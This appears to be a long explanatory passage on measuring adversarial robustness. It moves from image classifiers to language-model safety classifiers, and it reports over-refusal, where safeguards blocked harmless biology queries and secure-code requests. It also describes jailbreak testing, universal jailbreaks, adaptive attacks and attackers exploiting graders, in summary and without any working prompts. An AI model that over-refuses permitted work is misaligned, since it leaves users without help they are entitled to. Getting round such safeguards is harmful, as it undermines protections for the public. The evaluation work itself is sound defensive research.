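Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example. They divide a line into segments of length $\varepsilon$ and label them alternately. A classifier that labels every point correctly has 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, because an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring segment. A classifier that always predicts the same label scores 50% on both.

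They also split robust error into two parts, which in terms of accuracy gives

$$\text{Worst}=\text{Clean}-\text{share of inputs that are correct but within } \varepsilon \text{ of a decision boundary}$$

TRADES tries to shrink the second term by pushing the boundary away from the data. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on this goal for CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under 20-step PGD:

| Weight on robustness | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
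|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, going from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by just 0.25 points.

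Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in both constructed tasks touch or overlap, while those in common image datasets don't. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each training image to the nearest one of another class. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212, or 54 levels out of 255, so a budget of 8 levels is far too small to make two images from different classes identical, even if both are changed. On all four datasets tested, the separation was at least three times the budget after they excluded a few duplicate and noisy images.

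They then proved that a perfect classifier always exists for such data. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier picks the class that contains the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than $r$, its own class is less than $r$ away and every other class is more than $r$ away. The classifier is therefore still correct, and clean and robust accuracy are both 100%.

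The proof shows that a perfect classifier exists, but nobody knows how to build one for photographs. It would need the distance to every possible cat picture, while a real classifier has only its training pictures to learn from. New pictures may also lie closer together than any in the dataset. The "No Free Robustness" theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows that a learner may be unable to find a fully robust classifier from the data, even when one exists and the learner can reach 100% clean accuracy.

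Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that learning is the bottleneck. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images without an attack and 93.5% under PGD, but only 83.5% and 43.5% of the test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised TRADES from 84.5% to 84.7% clean accuracy and from 48.6% to 52.3% robust accuracy. Ten-step PGD is a weak test, but a method already at a hard limit could not have improved on both measures. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), Nakkiran has a different explanation, that the classifiers are too simple.

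The leaderboard's history supports Yang and colleagues too. The leading CIFAR-10 network is better than Mądry and colleagues' on both measures, so part of the early loss in clean accuracy came from the methods and data of the time. But nobody has yet removed the loss entirely, so anyone choosing a model today still has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up.

### When the defence is worth it

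If a share $q$ of the inputs is adversarial, a classifier's overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{Clean}+q\times\text{Robust}$$

The best undefended CIFAR-10 model has 99.5% clean accuracy, and we assume that attacks always fool it. By comparison, the defended model with the highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's data has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

| Share of adversarial inputs | Undefended | Defended |
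|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 93.6% |
| 1% | 98.5% | 93.4% |
| 7.3% | 92.2% | 92.3% |
| 20% | 79.6% | 89.9% |

At 1%, the undefended model makes about 150 mistakes in 10,000 inputs and the defended one about 660. The defended model catches 75 of the 100 attacks but makes almost 600 more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The break-even share is the loss of clean accuracy divided by the sum of that loss and the gain in robust accuracy:

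$$q^*=\frac{5.9}{5.9+75.28}\approx 7.3\%$$

The break-even share depends heavily on the baseline. It falls to 3.1% against an undefended model with 96.0% clean accuracy, the median of Bunzel's architecture-matched baselines for this ranking. It rises to 18% for a defended model with the ranking's average clean and robust accuracy, compared with the best undefended model. A small error in robust accuracy matters much less. The stronger attack lowered this defended model's robust accuracy to 73.10%, which moves the break-even share only from 7.3% to 7.5%.

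The same calculation can help set the weight in TRADES. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 improves overall accuracy only if more than 19% of inputs are adversarial, and raising it from 1 to 5 only if more than 47% are.

#### When some errors cost more

Overall accuracy treats every mistake alike. If a mistake on an adversarial input costs $k$ times as much as one on an ordinary input, the break-even share becomes

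$$q^*=\frac{5.9}{5.9+75.28\,k}$$

| Cost of an error on an adversarial input, relative to an ordinary error | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% |
| 1 | 7.3% |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.08% |

A spam filter might belong in the top row, because one more unwanted message does little harm, while losing a real one can do a lot. A malware detector might belong in the bottom row, because one infected file can shut down a company.

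$q$ is the hardest number to estimate. Yang and colleagues expect it to be tiny in most systems, and point out that a self-driving car will rarely encounter an adversarial street sign. But an undefended classifier may attract more attacks once people learn how to fool it, and a good defence may discourage them, so the owner should repeat the calculation for a range of values of $q$.

The formula also assumes that every adversarial input comes from an attack as strong as the one in the test. In Dong and colleagues' test with transferred attacks, the undefended network did as well as the adversarially trained one, so against those attacks the defence would not be worth its loss of clean accuracy at any value of $q$.

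### Training and running costs

Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training because it attacks each batch of images before training the network on it. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. Training with a single-step attack needs two of each, according to *SORA* (2026), and training with $K$ steps of PGD needs about $K+1$.

Measured slowdowns vary with the hardware and the code. In *Ignition Phase* (2025), one pass through the data took 19 seconds with ordinary training and 124 seconds with 20-step PGD, 6.4 times as long. Bartoldson and colleagues report that 10-step training takes nine times as long as ordinary training, and Zhang and colleagues put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold.

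Newer methods save some of this time. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cut a CIFAR-100 run from 37 minutes to 16 by selecting 20% of the samples. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports 12.7 seconds per pass, which is about the same as three-step PGD, while 40-step PGD takes 8.7 times as long.

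For a small network, adversarial training takes a few extra hours, which will rarely decide whether to use it. Networks at the top of the leaderboard need far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train on images of 32 × 32 pixels. They estimated that matching human accuracy under attack with the same methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors (GPUs) available in 2024.

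Once trained, the network runs as fast as an undefended one of the same architecture. The most robust networks tend to be large, but an owner can use a smaller, faster network by training it for longer. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the best network size for a given budget requires only about 10% more training computation. One of their networks, with 79 million parameters, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, beating an earlier leader with 267 million parameters.

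Purifiers, by contrast, add work to every input. *DRIFT* (2025) found that DiffPure takes 5.5 to 17.1 seconds per ImageNet image, depending on how much noise it adds, and uses about 7 GB of memory. At 5.5 seconds each, purifying a million images would take one GPU 64 days. The newer purifier in *NADD* (2026) takes 1.2 seconds per ImageNet image with 10 steps and 24.7 seconds with 200.

An owner pays this running cost on ordinary inputs too, so it belongs in the break-even calculation. If it comes to $m$ per input, and an error costs $c_n$ on an ordinary input and $c_a$ on an adversarial one, the defence is worth it when

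$$q\,c_a\times(\text{gain in robust accuracy})\ >\ (1-q)\,c_n\times(\text{loss of clean accuracy})+m$$

### Scoring defences that reject inputs

A detector can refuse to answer, so the evaluator has to decide when a refusal counts as a success. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, sets two conditions for counting an image as robust. The system must accept the unaltered image and label it correctly, so a detector that rejects everything scores zero. The system must also either reject or correctly label every allowed alteration of the image.

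Many papers report only separate error rates, but these give a lower limit on the score:

$$\text{Robust with rejection}\ \ge\ 1-(\text{clean error}+\text{false rejections}+\text{missed attacks})$$

Tramèr applied this to a CIFAR-10 detector with 5% clean error, 20% false rejections and at most 19% missed attacks. Subtracting these from 100% gives a lower bound of 56%. That bound is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure the 19%, and it was almost certainly too high.

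Tramèr's suspicion came from a proof that a detector robust to changes of size $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size $\varepsilon/2$. Given an altered picture, the classifier searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for any picture that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label. The search always succeeds, because the original is within $\varepsilon/2$ and the detector accepts it. Any picture it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly.

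This search would take far too much computation to use in practice, but it is a good check on published claims. The 56% detector had an $\ell_2$ budget of 4, so it implied a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, where the best known classifier had 10%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Tramèr admits that unlimited computation might make such classifiers possible, but thinks it more likely that the detectors were tested against weak attacks.

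#### A recent detector

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to check its answers. The system rejects an image when the second network gives too little probability to the classifier's label. On CIFAR-10, the classifier has 93.0% clean accuracy, and the system wrongly rejects 5.6% of ordinary images. Under a PGD attack on both networks together at 8/255, 57.2% of the examples that fooled the classifier also got past the check.

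Tramèr's formula gives a score of at least 1 − (7.0% + 5.6% + 57.2%), or about 30%. The true score is probably somewhat higher, because the formula can count one image twice and assumes that every attack fools the classifier. The system accepts and correctly labels at least 87.4% of ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, which is larger, has about the same clean accuracy and 44% robust accuracy. The system therefore has no clear advantage under this scoring. An $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 3.0, six times the usual one, got 95.6% of its examples past the check.

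The comparison changes if a rejection costs less than a wrong answer, for instance because a person can look at the image. Let $c_r$ be the cost of a rejection and $c_a$ the cost of an attack that succeeds. If the classifier would otherwise be fooled every time, adding the detector is worth it when

$$q\times 0.428\,(c_a-c_r)\ >\ (1-q)\times 0.0555\,c_r$$

If a rejection does a fifth as much harm as a successful attack, the detector is worth adding only when more than 3.1% of inputs are adversarial. If it does a fiftieth as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.26%. If it does as much harm as a successful attack, the detector is never worth adding.

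#### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one image in a thousand is adversarial and a system sees a million images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector catches 38.8% of PGD examples when set to reject 5% of ordinary images. It would catch 388 attacks and raise nearly 50,000 false alarms, or 129 for every attack caught. When set to reject 1% of ordinary images, it catches 21.5% of PGD examples and would raise 46 false alarms for every attack caught.

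*VoteAlign* (2026) aims for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and uses 100,000 ordinary images to test it. At that rate, the test should produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. A test on 1,000 images would produce about one, and could easily produce none.

#### Rejecting harmless changes

Tramèr's score treats the rejection of any altered image as a success, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this ignores the harm a rejection can do. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over. An attacker could also cause rejections just to disrupt a service.

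CCAT, a method that rejects inputs when the classifier's confidence is low, is an extreme case of a defence whose score depends on whether rejections count as errors. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, it rejected only 1.82% of ordinary digits and scored 75.5% on Tramèr's measure. But for 99.3% of the digits, it rejected at least one version altered by no more than 0.02. If those rejections count as errors, the score falls to at most 0.7%.

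Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a curve, with one score for each fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Rejecting an input counts as an error only if the input was changed by at most $\alpha\varepsilon$. With a budget of 8 levels, for example, rejecting a change of up to 4 levels is an error at $\alpha=0.5$. The curve gives Tramèr's score at $\alpha=0$ and ordinary robust accuracy, with every rejection counted as wrong, at $\alpha=1$.

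A system's owner can read off the point on the curve that matches how harmful rejections are to them, or average over the curve. The plain average is the right summary if rejecting an unchanged input is as harmful as a full error and the harm falls steadily to zero at the full budget. A detector whose score falls in a straight line from 75% at $\alpha=0$ to 5% at $\alpha=1$ would then score 40%.

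## Apply the measure to safety classifiers for language models

A safety classifier reads the messages going into a language model, the answers coming out, or both, and labels them harmful or acceptable. The system blocks whatever the classifier labels harmful, or passes the request to a less capable model. Attackers try to get past the classifier with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a system give an answer it is meant to refuse. The classifier's accuracy on adversarial inputs is the share of jailbreaks it catches.

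The classifier is usually one part of the defence. A jailbreak succeeds if the classifier misses it, the language model agrees to answer, and the answer is harmful. Evaluators therefore often report the attack success rate of the whole system, which can be well below the share of attacks that the classifier misses.

### What is lost in the move from images to text

In a test on images, the attacker may make only small changes to a given picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that jailbreaks have no meaningful limit of this kind. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog isn't an interesting attack, because the correct label changes too. But a harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it, so any prompt can count as an attack. Without an agreed limit, evaluators have no standard strength of attack at which to compare two defences, and certified accuracy,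 which also needs a limit, loses its meaning.

Searching for attacks is also harder with text than with images. PGD follows the gradient by changing pixels slightly, but a prompt is made of separate words that can't be changed slightly, and there is no formula for harm that could serve as the loss. Rando and colleagues say that automated search over text is often close to random search, and that human experts find many of the strongest attacks. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a text filter than for an image classifier.

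Evaluators usually use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is harmful. Judges are less reliable than people, and attackers can fool them. They can also inflate the scores of some defences. A filter that works like the judge will tend to make the same mistakes, so it can get a near-perfect score while missing the attacks that the judge misses.

### Why catching attacks is not enough

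Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are attacks. A classifier blocks 95% of the attacks and 1% of the legitimate messages. It misses 50 attacks and blocks 9,990 legitimate messages, so only 8.7% of the messages it blocks are attacks. Its overall accuracy is 99.0%, lower than the 99.9% accuracy of a classifier that blocks nothing.

The next table keeps the catch rate at 95% and varies the false-alarm rate. Anthropic has reported refusal figures of 44%, 0.38% and 0.05% for successive versions of its classifiers.

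| False-alarm rate | Attacks missed | Legitimate messages blocked | Share of blocked messages that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 50 | 439,560 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.38% | 50 | 3,796 | 20% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 500 | 66% |

All four classifiers have the same accuracy on attacks, but few services could use the one in the top row. The break-even calculation for image defences also applies here, if we replace lost clean accuracy with refusals and count the cost of running the classifier on all one million messages.

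### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built against jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The defence starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what is allowed and what isn't. A language model uses the rules to write many harmful and harmless examples, which the team varies by translating them, rewording them and adding the styles of known jailbreaks. The team then trains two classifiers on these examples. One checks each prompt, and the other checks the answer as the protected model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

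The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers and many more examples of harmless content. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, the attack success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

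The 86% is high partly because the team had removed prompts that failed even against a model with no safety training. A Claude model with ordinary safety training and no classifiers had an attack success rate of only about 14% on a sample of prompts from people who had attacked the prototype. Sharma and colleagues think many of those attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, so the answers were no longer harmful. Attack success rate depends on the choice of prompts, just as robust accuracy depends on the choice of test images.

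Refusals rose by 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic notes that the rise was not statistically significant, but a paired comparison would probably have found it significant. Adding a filter can't remove a refusal, so unless the model's own refusals varied between runs, all 19 differences are added refusals. McNemar's test statistic, described earlier, would then be 19, far above the threshold of 3.84.

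### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of prompts measures how well a filter handles attacks written before the test, but real attackers can see what the filter blocks and try something else.

Anthropic also tested its classifiers against people who could do this. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype. No jailbreak they reported got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. This is good evidence that the prototype was robust, but it also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which should make a filter hard to get past.

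In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight questions on chemical weapons. The system held out for five days against 339 participants. On the last two days, four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The system's earlier attack success rate of 4.4% on fixed prompts was of little use in predicting that someone would find a universal jailbreak within a week. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

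Other defences have done much worse against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (October 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with adaptive attacks and got past most of them over 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The image defences described earlier show the same pattern.

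#### New prompts that do not adapt

A classifier's accuracy can fall sharply on new prompts, even if they weren't adapted to that classifier. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts. The classifier with the best overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

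The two sets had very different shares of harmful prompts, which exaggerates the drop in accuracy. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A classifier that allowed everything would have scored 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set. But this difference can't explain the whole drop. Qwen3Guard caught at least 85% of the harmful prompts in the public set, even if all its errors there were missed attacks, and at most 36% of those in the new set.

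Young suspects that the classifiers' training data included the public prompts. But the new prompts were also of different kinds, such as harmful requests presented as business or research tasks, so they may have been harder. Young proposes judging classifiers mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts. The gap in accuracy between the public and new prompts can't be the only criterion, though, because a classifier that did equally badly on both would have no gap.

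#### Differences between kinds of attack

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much the kind of attack matters. It tested three Claude models without the filters that surround them in use, so the results reflect the models' own safety training rather than a classifier. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judges called the answer harmful.

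| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search that responds to the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Someone who tested only fixed templates would conclude that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were almost impossible to jailbreak. The adaptive search succeeded about 50 times as often on Opus 4.8, but part of that difference comes from how Franco counted attempts. Franco used six templates for each of the 7,826 harmful requests and counted each template as a separate attempt. The templates' 80 successes could therefore cover at most 1.0% of the requests, while the search succeeded on 8.5%, at least eight times as many.

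### The second version of the classifiers

Anthropic later retested its earlier design and found several universal jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced part of the weakness to checking prompts and answers separately. The output classifier did not have access to the prompt, so it could pass an answer whose harmful meaning was clear only from the prompt. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt.

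The exchange classifier was more robust but needed 50% more computation. To reduce this, the team first screened conversations with a classifier that needed less computation, and sent only the flagged ones to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first screening because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from signals the language model already produces while it writes. For one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, which combines the probe's score with a larger classifier's score.

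Paid testers searched each version for high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Added computation, relative to the earlier design | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
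| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the language model, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Across the three newer systems, testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This is better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps. But testers build on what they have already tried, so the attempts weren't independent, and the questions and payments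 changed between rounds.

Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the earlier design, after an average of 27 hours of work, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none for the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the paid programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but the same kind of testing had missed the ones the outside experts found.

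The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was the rise in refusals in the 2025 test. Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the earlier design on production traffic, where its refusal rate was 0.073%. Against that baseline, the drop was about 32%. The final system refused slightly more than the two versions before it.

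### Adjusting a classifier after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and other subjects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Within days, Amazon researchers found a narrower way past the cybersecurity safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier blocks one known attack technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure measures only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

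The Amazon case also shows why counting successes can mislead. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, so the jailbreak gave an attacker little that wasn't already available. An attack success rate would count it the same as a jailbreak that unlocked everything. Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, even if it works reliably.

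False alarms are also hard to define, because Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. An evaluator could count these refusals as errors or as intended behaviour. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions on average, but that figure includes activations on harmful requests. It also counts sessions, which can contain many messages, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries refused by the earlier system. SC Media reported complaints from security researchers, one of whom had triggered the safeguards by asking for secure code.

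Fable 5's safeguards initially blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced these blocks by about 85%. The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but it published no miss rate from before or after the change. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more lenient one.

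### When the judge is wrong

Attackers can exploit the grader as well as the defence. In the test of Anthropic's prototype, many of the most successful reports used harmless-sounding versions of the questions or very long answers that gained points by including a lot of material. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. Another fault appeared in the public challenge, where the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of them.

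*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from attacked language models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often gave the same wrong label.

The sample makes judges look worse than they would in ordinary use. It includes only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so it leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But evaluators count flagged answers as successful attacks, so errors on them matter a great deal. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers as harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless).

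False alarms by the judge favour attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that produces 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of counting as a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for these errors.

The correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. With a precision of 22%, a reported success rate of 50% becomes 11%. Evaluators can also collect several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If the judge's errors were independent, five flagged answers would include at least one harmful answer 71% of the time.

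Neither method finds the harmful answers that the judge missed, and these make a defence look safer than it is. To estimate how many the judge missed, people have to read a random sample of the answers it passed as well as those it flagged. They also need a clear standard for harm. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice, while Anthropic's graders looked for specific, detailed information. The difference matters because a jailbreak can make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.
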